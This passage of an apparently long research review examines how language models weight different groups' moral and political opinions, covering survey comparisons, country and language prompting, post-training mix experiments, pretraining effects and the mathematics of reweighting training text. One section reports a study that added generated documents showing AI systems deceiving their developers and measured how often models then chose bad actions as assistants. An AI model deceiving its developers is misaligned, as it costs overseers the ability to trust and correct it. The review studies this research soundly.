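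Telling models how the same subpopulation had answered three related questions worked better, improving both accuracy and equality in most cases. One version of this method cut GLM-4-9B's index from 0.0486 to 0.0255. But the method requires survey answers from the group, so it does little for groups whose opinions nobody has recorded.

Further training had smaller effects. Extra training in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish made Llama 2 more accurate, on average, for speakers of that language. The average gain for Arabic was about 1.6 percent, but the change ranged from a 1.2 percent loss in Jordan to a 3.4 percent gain in Morocco. One body of Arabic text may represent some Arabic-speaking countries much better than others. Training on preference data mostly failed to improve accuracy or equality, though human labels usually preserved accuracy better than AI labels.

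### Naming a country or changing the language

The way a prompt indicates a country affects the model's answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. They asked each question in the local language without naming a country, told the model that the user came from a particular country, told it to answer as someone from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

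The table shows how much closer each version brought the model to people's real answers, compared with asking in English and naming no country. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a local person | Predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
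| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts that named a country worked about equally well. But even GPT-5.4's improvement of 0.073 removed only about a fifth of its original distance from people's answers. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts.

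The small effect of mentioning the user's country matters most for ordinary use. When told only where the user lived, GPT-5.4 matched local opinion much less closely than it could predict it. It had some information about local opinion but did not use most of it in its own answer. It is unclear whether it should, since someone from Egypt who asks for advice may not want the average Egyptian's opinion.

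Naming a country in the prompt can also make a model exaggerate that country's views. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent of the time, while about 31 percent of Americans and of Russians did. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9 percent of the time. It chose "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent of the time, although 42.1 percent of Russians do.

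Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, placed models' answers on a map of the world's cultures based on the World Values Survey. When they told a model to answer as a "typical person", its answers landed among those of Catholic European countries. Naming another country moved the answers towards that country, but not far enough.

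The researchers converted real respondents' survey answers into short descriptions of each person's values, told the model to answer new questions as each person, and averaged the results. This usually predicted national opinion better than naming the country or listing people's age, education and similar traits. The largest gains were for countries such as Ghana that training data tend to underrepresent. The researchers decided how much each person counted by sampling the respondents and averaging the model's answers, so the results provide little evidence of how much weight the model's default answer gives different people's views.

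A perfectly fitted model should give more weight to Hindi speakers' opinions when it is prompted in Hindi. But in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, changing the language hardly improved the match between models' answers and people's opinions, and often made it slightly worse. Durmus and colleagues also found that their model's answers in Russian were still closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

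*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about moral judgments. In one test, 13 models judged dilemmas in six languages, and the researchers compared the results with the majority verdicts of people who had judged the same dilemmas in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If using a language simply made the models judge as its speakers do, the scores should have been about equal in all six.

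A model's weaker command of Hindi could produce the same pattern, because the model may misread a dilemma or reason less carefully about it, so the low score does not prove that it applied Western values in Hindi. Farid and colleagues examined one model's reasoning in detail. That reasoning focused mainly on consequences in five languages but on duties in Hindi, which suggests a mixture of influences. Changing the language can change a verdict without reliably bringing it closer to what speakers of that language think.

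### Are the answers stable enough to interpret?

Many of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and critics argue that a model's choices depend too much on how researchers ask. If a model approves of an act 70 percent of the time when "acceptable" is the first option but 50 percent of the time when it is the second, neither figure alone is a good measure of its opinion. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) cites work by Röttger and colleagues (2024) on flaws in the usual ways of measuring models' opinions, including refusals and inconsistent answers. It links some of these problems to the sensitivity to prompt formatting that Sclar and colleagues (2024) studied.

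Researchers can reduce the effects of wording and order by varying both. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and their main results held. Jian and colleagues compared five ways of describing a person to the model and found that accuracy varied by less than 1.3 percent. Dierking and colleagues presented every pair of options in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which would give 60 percent in the example above.

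Elle studied seven reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, rather than generated answers. How closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on which model it was. But the models ranked groups of Americans in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups, so comparisons between income groups are much more reliable.

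These reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. OpenAI's feedback-trained models in the 2023 study leaned towards the opinions of well-educated people. A stable result for one set of models therefore may not hold for another.

Averaging over orders and wordings also doesn't help if the multiple-choice format itself changes the answer. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, some models refused only 1 or 2 percent of the time, although their developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues. When Durmus and colleagues let their model explain its choice on sex between unmarried adults, the model also wrote that it did not really make moral judgments. Dierking and colleagues found that their models' default answers moved in the same direction in free-form writing as in multiple choice, but some models that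 could no longer choose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, uses real conversations instead of forced-choice questions. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, the researchers found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore come away with different impressions of how good it was.

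This supports the claim that language affects the values models express in ordinary use, but it is more about the manner of the answers than their moral verdicts. The Decoder points out that Claude itself labelled the values, and that Anthropic could not completely rule out language bias in the labelling. Anthropic does not yet know which features of the training data cause the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data.

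### From answers to weights

Even perfectly stable answers would not directly reveal how much weight each group has. Suppose group A approves of an act 80 percent of the time, group B approves 30 percent of the time, and a model approves 70 percent of the time. If the model's answer is a weighted average of the two groups' opinions and w is A's weight, then

0.70 = 0.80w + 0.30(1 − w),

so w = (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.8. This is A's implied weight. If A made up only 20 percent of the population, each of its members would have 16 times the weight of each member of B.

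With a third group, the calculation has more than one answer. If group C approves of the act 75 percent of the time, all three sets of weights in the table give the model's 70 percent, including one in which A has no weight.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Approval on this question | Approval on a second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 70% | 28% |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 70% | 57% |
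| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 70% | 87% |

The last column assumes that A, B and C approve of a second act 20, 60 and 90 percent of the time. The model's answer to that question would distinguish the three sets of weights only if the weights were the same for both questions, but in a pretrained model they depend on the prompt. If the weights can change freely, each new question adds one equation and two unknowns, so a longer survey would not determine them.

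A model can also resemble a group to which it gives no weight. Suppose liberals approve of a policy 80 percent of the time and conservatives 20 percent. A model that weights the two groups equally will approve 50 percent of the time. If moderates also approve 50 percent of the time, the model will match them exactly, even if they wrote none of the training text. This may partly explain why the pretrained models in the 2023 study looked moderate. Similarly, a model whose answers fall among those of Catholic European countries did not necessarily learn them from Catholic Europeans.

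Sharpening makes even the two-group calculation unreliable. If A and B have equal weight, their approval rates average 55 percent, or odds of about 1.22 to 1. Raising those odds to the power of 4.2 gives about 2.33 to 1, or 70 percent. The answer that seemed to show a weight of 0.8 for A can therefore come from equal weights and mild sharpening, well below what developers typically use.

Some real answers do not fit any weighted average of the groups being compared. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model chose the economy 1.35 percent of the time, compared with 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.7 percent of Turks and 83.1 percent of Russians. Fitting the model's answer as a weighted average of Americans and Russians requires weights of about 1.95 and −0.95, but a weight cannot be negative. Either people outside these three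 countries had a large influence, or sharpening, post-training or the form of the question changed the answer.

The people in a survey also differ from the people who wrote the training text. Pollsters try to reach a cross-section of each country, including people who never write online. If Nigerians who post in English are more individualist than other Nigerians, a model could give the Nigerians in its training data their full share of weight and still look too individualist compared with the survey.

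A close match between a model and the public would not prove equal weighting either. If 60 percent of every group approves of an act, any weighting of the groups gives 60 percent. The permutation test compares models trained on different arrangements of the same opinions, but a survey covers only one arrangement. To find out whether the weights are unequal, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the model.

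## What happens when the mix of opinions in training is changed

Studies of existing models can show that skewed text and skewed answers are correlated, but not that one causes the other. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measures the political lean of documents in several training sets and finds that it correlates strongly with the positions of most models that have only been pretrained. The skew may well be the cause, but text on one side of an issue may also differ in style or quality from text on the other, and the wording of the test questions may favour one side. Researchers can rule out these other explanations by retraining models and changing only the share of each opinion in the training text.

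### Two groups in eleven proportions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of opinions in post-training. They used the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had put to models, and compared two groups of Americans at a time: Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

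Liu and colleagues used half of the questions for training, each reworded in 25 ways, and held back the other half. This gave the party training set 2,500 examples. They made eleven versions of the set that differ only in their answers. In each version, a proportion p of the examples have the Democrats' most common answer and the rest have the Republicans', with p running from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

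Comparing p = 30 percent with p = 70 percent is close to the permutation test. Going from one to the other is as if two equally large groups swapped opinions while each kept writing as much as before.

The researchers trained three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers): Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They used three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the answer in each example, much as pretraining does with ordinary text.
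- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a prompt, here eight, and training makes those with above-average scores more probable.

Every model went through SFT first, because SFT taught it to answer with an option number. Some models then went through DPO, GRPO or both, in either order, giving five training paths. In the main experiment, only the last stage used a lopsided mix of opinions, and any earlier stages used a balanced one.

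The agreement score measures which group a trained model sides with. If the model's most probable answer matches group 1 on n₁ questions and group 2 on n₂ questions, then

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

The amplification score measures how much more lopsided the model's agreement is than the training mix. It equals Agr(p) − p when p is above one half, and p − Agr(p) when p is below it. Suppose 70 percent of the training answers are Democratic, and the model sides with Democrats on 85 questions and with Republicans on 15. Its agreement score is 0.85 and its amplification score is 15 percentage points.

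### Amplification on the questions in training

On questions that training covered, the models' answers were almost always more lopsided than the mix. The table averages the results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixes between 10 and 90 percent.

| Training path | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, other questions |
|---|---|---|
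| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

For comparison, a model that sided with the better-represented group on every question would average +25 points. A model that followed the mix exactly would average 0, and one that agreed equally with both groups whatever the mix would average −25. Of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups, 44 had positive amplification on covered questions. The exception was Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO, at −5.7. Results like these clearly fail the permutation test, because swapping the two groups' opinions reverses which group the model sides with.

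The training method mattered more than the model or the pair of groups. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) similarly found earlier that different preference-training methods can give models different values even when the preference data are the same. The weight a model gives a group therefore depends on the training method as well as on the group's share of the examples.

Part of the amplification arises because the score counts only the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70 percent on every question, matching a 70 percent mix. Its agreement score is then 1 instead of 0.7. That is the right measure for someone who sees only the most probable answer, but it doesn't show that training distorted the probabilities.

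Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a score based on the model's full distribution of answers. Amplification was smaller, especially after SFT, but it was still there. However, this score can also show amplification where training added none, because it compares the model with the groups' real survey answers. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans favour a policy. If 60 percent of the training answers are Democratic, a model that favours the policy 60 percent of the time has matched its training data. But it is further from the Republicans than actual Democrats are, so it gets the maximum agreement of 1.

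The evidence that training itself made the answers more confident is stronger for DPO. Confidence was measured from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when one option is certain. On covered questions with a balanced mix, the models scored below 0.25 after SFT alone but about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. So after DPO they usually favored one side strongly, even though their training examples were evenly split.

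In the same policy example, if these Democrats wrote 60 percent of some ordinary text and the Republicans wrote the rest, 51 percent of it would favour the policy. In the experiment, 60 percent of the answers would, because each group's most common answer stands for the whole group. The two parties' real answers were similar on many of the questions, so a mix with 60 percent Democratic answers in this simplified form is much more lopsided than ordinary text written 60 percent by Democrats would be.

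### Other questions, and reasoning before answering

On questions about other subjects, which were held back from training, the models also moved towards the group that supplied more of the training answers, but by less. Agreement changed mostly as the share of Democratic answers rose from 30 to 70 percent, and changed little outside that range.

The size of this spillover depended on the groups. Amplification on the other questions averaged about −3 points for party, −5 for religion and −15 for education. A model unaffected by the mix would score −25, so the spillover was weakest for education. This is probably because someone's view on one political question is a good predictor of their view on another, while graduates' answers have less of a common pattern.

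Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found a similar spread with a different kind of opinion. They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with a single belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. The models then chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question that training had not covered. Mixing in reactions based on another belief weakened the effect. What people write about one subject can therefore increase or reduce their influence on another, and counting the text on each moral question would miss this.

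Liu and colleagues also trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. Each SFT and DPO example included a short argument for its answer, written by GPT-5.4. On questions covered in training, the models now agreed with each party about as often as that party's answers appeared in the mix, so a model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers sided with Democrats on roughly 70 percent of these questions. On other questions, changing the mix affected agreement less than it had without reasoning.

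This looks like proportional representation across questions, but not within each question. The models' confidence after reasoning was close to 1 whatever the mix, so they still gave the same answer to a given question almost every time. They would give the Republican answer almost every time on about 30 percent of the questions and almost never on the rest. A perfectly fitted pretrained model would instead give the Republican answer 30 percent of the time on every question.

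Amplification without reasoning persisted when the researchers changed the random seed or the wording of the prompts, diluted the opinions with general training examples, adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, or started from models that had already been post-trained. But all these tests compare two groups, one of which always has at least half of the examples. They can't show whether two smaller groups would outvote a larger one, or whether a model would withhold judgment when its dominant groups disagree, so they don't distinguish a weighted majority from an oligarchy.

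### Undoing a lean

Liu and colleagues tested whether more balanced training can correct a model that already favours one group. They made eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then varied the mix of opinions in a final stage of training and looked for the mix at which agreement returned to 0.5.

A further round of SFT restored equal agreement from every starting point, using a mix that was always between 40 and 60 percent Democratic, even for the most one-sided models. With DPO, a balanced mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Combinations of DPO and GRPO were even less reliable. The table shows how many of the eleven starting points could not reach equal agreement with any mix, including in repeat tests on the other two models.

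| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The methods' objectives explain much of this. SFT trains a model to match the fractions in the new examples, regardless of which answers it favoured before. DPO's objective depends on how the model's probabilities change from their starting values, and if each answer wins half of the comparisons, the optimum is to leave them unchanged. By the sharpening formula, with the β of 0.1 used here, if a model initially favours one answer by 1,000 to 1, the opposing answer must win about two-thirds of the comparisons to become equally probable.

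GRPO has a different difficulty, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a model gives one answer 99.9 percent of the time, all eight of its attempts will be identical in about 99 percent of cases. Identical attempts get the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. This may also be why SFT followed by DPO and GRPO amplified the mix least yet preserved old leanings most. DPO leaves the model confident, so its attempts rarely differ and GRPO can change little.

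Two features of the design probably exaggerate the differences between methods. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. In the three-stage paths, the first two stages both used the lopsided mix, so the final stage had to undo a lean that the model had learned twice. The repair tests also covered only political party and only questions from the training set, so a model that agrees equally with both parties on those questions may still favour one of them on others.

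Earlier training could affect how a model responded to further training, even after its answers had changed. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that sided with Democrats at the end of three-stage training and trained them further on Republican answers. On average, this reversed 28 percent of the Democratic answers in models that had sided with Democrats from the start, compared with 83 percent in models that had begun on the Republican side. The difference was smaller after two-stage training, at 26 and 37 percent.

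A lean could also pass from one model to another through text that had nothing to do with opinions. The researchers had the Llama models answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the lean of the model that wrote their training answers, for every path, pair of groups and type of question. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a group's judgments can gain weight in a way that counting the opinions in the training data would miss.

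### What a model keeps from pretraining

Post-training starts from a model that already has leanings, and identical post-training may not remove them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten leading reward models, which start out as language models. They compared the scores these models gave to possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

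Different developers had trained these models on different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma, using the same preferences and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed early in training. With a set of about 77,000 preferences, it stabilised about a third of the way through and never closed. In other runs, offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Even that many did not close the gap between either the Llama or the Gemma model and a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model.

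The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models after pretraining alone, which is good evidence that it began there. This is weaker evidence about whose text caused the difference, because Llama and Gemma also differ in their design and in many choices their developers made, and the experiment did not vary the pretraining text. Most of the evidence also comes from one-word answers, and preferring the word "freedom" differs from making a moral judgment. But the finding means that two developers could give the same annotators the same number of votes and still end up with different reward models.

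A model's existing lean can also change how much new text shifts its opinions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, which already leaned left, on either 200 left-wing or 200 right-wing answers about economics. When the researchers added 200 neutral examples on subjects such as programming, the left-wing version was still significantly shifted in all ten other policy areas they tested, though by about half as much as without the neutral examples. The right-wing version remained significantly shifted in only two, environment and science. Equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text had unequal effects because the right-wing text opposed the model's existing lean.

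### Changing the pretraining text

The question of text share mainly concerns pretraining, where the corresponding experiment is much harder. In an early attempt, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected news and social media posts from the American left, centre and right, and continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection. Liu and colleagues count this among the evidence that training text can affect the political opinions a model expresses. But the experiment compares text from one side with text from another, so it doesn't show how the weight a model gives to a group's judgments grows with that group's share of the text.

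Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, also varied the amount of text. They write that training many models from scratch on different mixes would be too expensive, so they continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They used three collections of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. They then gave all the models the same kind of English post-training.

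Training the model on 6,400 scripted articles made its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two collections had the same effect, but less strongly. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 web pages said yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The other state media articles covered the same events as the scripted ones, so the scripted wording itself seems to matter.

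The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese, and also present in English. We would expect this pattern if a prompt's language makes the model give more weight to the people who wrote in that language. The experiment also shows how few documents might be enough to produce the effect in a language with little other text. But adding documents at the end of pretraining may give them more influence than mixing them in throughout. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how well the procedure imitates the training of commercial models.

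At least one team has varied the opinionated text used to train models from scratch, though the opinions were about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They added generated documents, amounting to about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations to some training sets, and a similar amount in which they behave badly, for instance by deceiving their developers, to others. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant.

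| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the added text | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With about 1% of bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| With about 1% of good examples added | 9% | 6% |

So 1 percent of the text moved the models' answers by as much as 36 percentage points. The effect can be this large because it depends on the share of the text about a given situation, not the share of all the text. Tice and colleagues generated almost 3,000 documents on each side for every situation covered, and ordinary web text probably contains very little about most of these situations.

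Relevance doesn't explain why the good examples had six times the effect of an equal amount of bad ones. After all the models had received the same post-training, those pretrained with good examples still did best. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, they made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for models with ordinary pretraining. But the models pretrained with bad examples now also behaved better than the ordinary ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If the same holds for moral opinions, adding a group's text in pretraining could sometimes reduce that group's weight in the finished model.

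Other pretraining experiments vary the mix more systematically but don't measure opinions. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) comes closest to the design of Liu and colleagues. It describes models with about a billion parameters, trained on text in which the share of posts from 4chan, a forum known for toxic content, ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points. The researchers tested the models' general knowledge and ability to recognise toxic language. A similar series using two groups' moral writing would be a much better test of whether a group's share of the text determines how much weight a model gives that group's moral judgments.

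Work on facts gives some reason to doubt that a model would weigh moral views in proportion to how often they appear in training. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained models on problems that each appeared once with the correct answer and once with a false one. The models gave the correct answer more weight even when the false answers followed a pattern they could learn, whereas a model that copied frequencies would have weighted the two equally. A moral view that follows from a simple principle might have a similar advantage over an equally common view that doesn't, though nobody seems to have tested this.

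Very small shares of the training text may have no effect on a model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that changing 0.001 percent of the text in continued pretraining generally had no measurable effect on a model's behaviour, while changing 0.1 percent had a significant one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model of limited size gains nothing by learning from a small, fact-rich collection until that collection's share of the text passes a threshold, because the model does better to use its capacity on the rest. The threshold is lower for larger models. If opinions behave like facts in this respect, what a small language community writes about a moral question could have no effect on a small model's answer but some effect on the answer of a larger model trained on the same text.

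## Whether reweighting can restore equal weight

When too few young people answer a survey, researchers can adjust for this by counting each young respondent's answers more heavily. A developer could reweight training text in the same way, by choosing the population the model should reflect, sorting the texts by group, and multiplying the weight of each group's text by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the text.

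For the three groups in the earlier example, the correction factors are:

| Group | Population share | Text share | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 0.29 |
| B | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 10 |

After correction, each group's share of the weighted text equals its share of the population. A perfectly fitted pretrained model would then output approval of the disputed act with a probability of 0.38, the proportion of people who approve, instead of 0.67.

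The target depends on which population the developer chooses to represent. If half of the model's users belonged to A, 30 percent to B and 20 percent to C, a developer who wanted to reflect those users would set the target at 0.56. The correction holds only for prompts equally typical of all three groups. The factors change each group's share of the text but not how probable a prompt is in that group's writing, so after the correction, four sentences typical of C would raise C's weight from 50 to 94 percent.

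### What large factors cost

Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a small amount of text. Statisticians measure this with a formula named after Leslie Kish, which gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here wᵢ is the weight of passage i. The formula follows from assuming that the passages vary independently, each with variance σ². A simple average of n passages then has variance σ²/n, and a weighted average has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². The effective sample size is the n that makes these two variances equal.

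Out of 1,000 relevant passages, A wrote 700, B wrote 250 and C wrote 50. After correction the weights still add up to 1,000, but their squares add up to about 5,417, and C's 50 passages account for 5,000 of that. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,417, or about 185, so the weighted collection is about as informative as 185 unweighted passages. If 15 of C's 50 passages happened to be approving instead of 10, the corrected approval rate would rise from 38 to 43 percent.

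The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, so it is only a rough guide here. A developer with trillions of words might not mind losing four-fifths of them, but only a few of those words may concern a particular moral question.

Limiting the largest factor gives a more stable result that is further from the population's opinion:

| Limit on C's factor | Approval | Effective sample |
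|---|---|---|
| No reweighting of any group | 0.67 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 10 (full correction) | 0.38 | 18% |

### Silent people and unusual writers

Reweighting can't represent people who wrote nothing, and even when a group has plenty of text, its writers may not be typical of the group. Suppose that 10 of the 50 people in C live in cities, where 60 percent approve of the act, and 40 live in the countryside, where 10 percent do, so 20 percent of C approves. If the city residents wrote 80 percent of C's text, half of that text expresses approval. Multiplying C's text by 10 then gives a total of 0.53, which is closer to the true 0.38 than the uncorrected 0.685 but still above one half. A factor of 10 also multiplies any misrepresentation within C by 10.

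The developer could fix this by treating city and country residents as separate groups and weighting them by factors of 2.5 and 40. The result would again be 0.38, but the effective sample would fall from 18 to 6 percent. Finer groups represent people better but leave less text to rely on. Treating a broad group as one can also fail some of its members in practice. In Jian and colleagues' tests, extra Arabic training improved simulations of Moroccans but slightly worsened those of Jordanians.

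All these corrections also require knowing who wrote what, which developers often can't tell from web text. Language is the main exception, because software can detect it automatically.

### Repeating scarce text

A developer can reweight a passage by scaling its contribution to the training error or by showing it to the model more often. *DataFlex* (2026), which describes software for choosing training data, treats selecting and mixing data as special cases of reweighting. For example, discarding a passage gives it a weight of zero.

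*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that multiplying errors and repeating text are equivalent if every training step uses the whole data set. Real training uses a small random batch at each step, and multiplying errors then makes the steps noisier than repeating text does, because a rare passage with a large weight occasionally causes a big jump. The paper's expression for this noise is the sum, over groups, of the squared desired share divided by the text share. For A, B and C it equals 5.4, the same factor by which Kish's formula shrinks the sample.

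In the translation experiments, one language pair had 600,000 examples and the other had at least 40 million. Repeating the smaller set made training faster, but with heavy repetition the model began to overfit, getting better at those examples but worse at new ones. Given enough training, moderate versions of the two methods reached about the same error.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a simple formula for the number of repetitions:

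r = h × D_total / D_target,

where D_total is the length of the training run, D_target is the amount of distinct text from the scarce source, and h is the share of training devoted to it. If the run is as long as the whole collection, r equals the correction factor. C's text would appear 10 times, and a model would process only 29 percent of A's text. By the page counts given earlier, Hindi text would appear nearly 40 times and Amharic about 90 times.

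Some repetition of training text does no harm. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that small German models did better after 3.6 passes over carefully filtered text than after one pass over more varied text. But those tests measured general performance, and a filter that keeps less text may also keep fewer people's opinions. According to *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), repetition beyond some threshold makes a model memorise more and generalise worse, and larger models reach that threshold after fewer passes.

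Repetition may also achieve nothing. In one experiment in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, generated biographies made up 20 percent of a very small model's training text. The model learned almost none of them, even after processing each about 3,000 times. One remedy was to discard some biographies at random and repeat the rest more often. Doing the same with opinions would increase a group's influence on the model by excluding some of its members' opinions. Opinions may be easier to learn than biographies, however, because many members of a group may express the same moral view, while a biography contains facts about one person.

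Li, Xu and colleagues propose heavily repeating text from languages with little data early in training, then returning all languages to their natural shares. In translation, compared with using natural shares throughout, this raised results for languages with little data by 3.1 points on a standard quality scale and lowered them for the languages with the most data by only 0.2 points. It is a doubtful way to give people's moral judgments equal weight, though, because training would end on the original skewed mix, which could bring back the unequal weighting.

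### Whether large networks respond to weights

A large network may also end up behaving the same way whatever weights the developer chooses. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected deep networks early in training but had less and less effect as training continued, provided the network could separate the training examples into their correct classes. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites this and later work as evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. It also cites work showing that a different error function can compensate when weights have no effect.

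Weights can stop mattering when a network fits every training example perfectly. The error on each example is then zero, and ten times zero is still zero, so the same solution is best under any set of positive weights.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied what happens before that point. They trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without reweighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

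The paper also analyses a simplified network mathematically. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to learn to distinguish the rare classes as the common ones. Weights based on the square root of each class's frequency remove this delay. With or without these weights, the network eventually reaches the same solution.

Weights should matter more for moral disagreement than for digit recognition. Each digit has one correct label, but if the same question is followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in another, no model can predict both perfectly. However long training lasts, the weighted error is smallest when the model's probability of "yes" equals the weighted share of "yes" answers. Balanced retraining also suggests that weights matter, since Liu and colleagues could change which party a model sided with by changing the mix of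 answers. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods, calls weights on whole categories of text critically important for training language models.

Reweighting could again have little effect when texts are repeated many times. Real passages rarely share exactly the same wording, so a large model might memorise which verdict follows each one. It would then have almost no error left on either side for the weights to scale. This is most likely for the scarcest text, which needs the most repetition. No experiment seems to have tested this for moral opinions.

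### Raising language shares to a power

Developers of multilingual models already reweight text by language, usually to make the model competent in more languages. They raise each language's share of the text, p, to a power between 0 and 1, then divide by the total so that the new shares add up to one:

new share of language l = p_l^α / Σ_k p_k^α.

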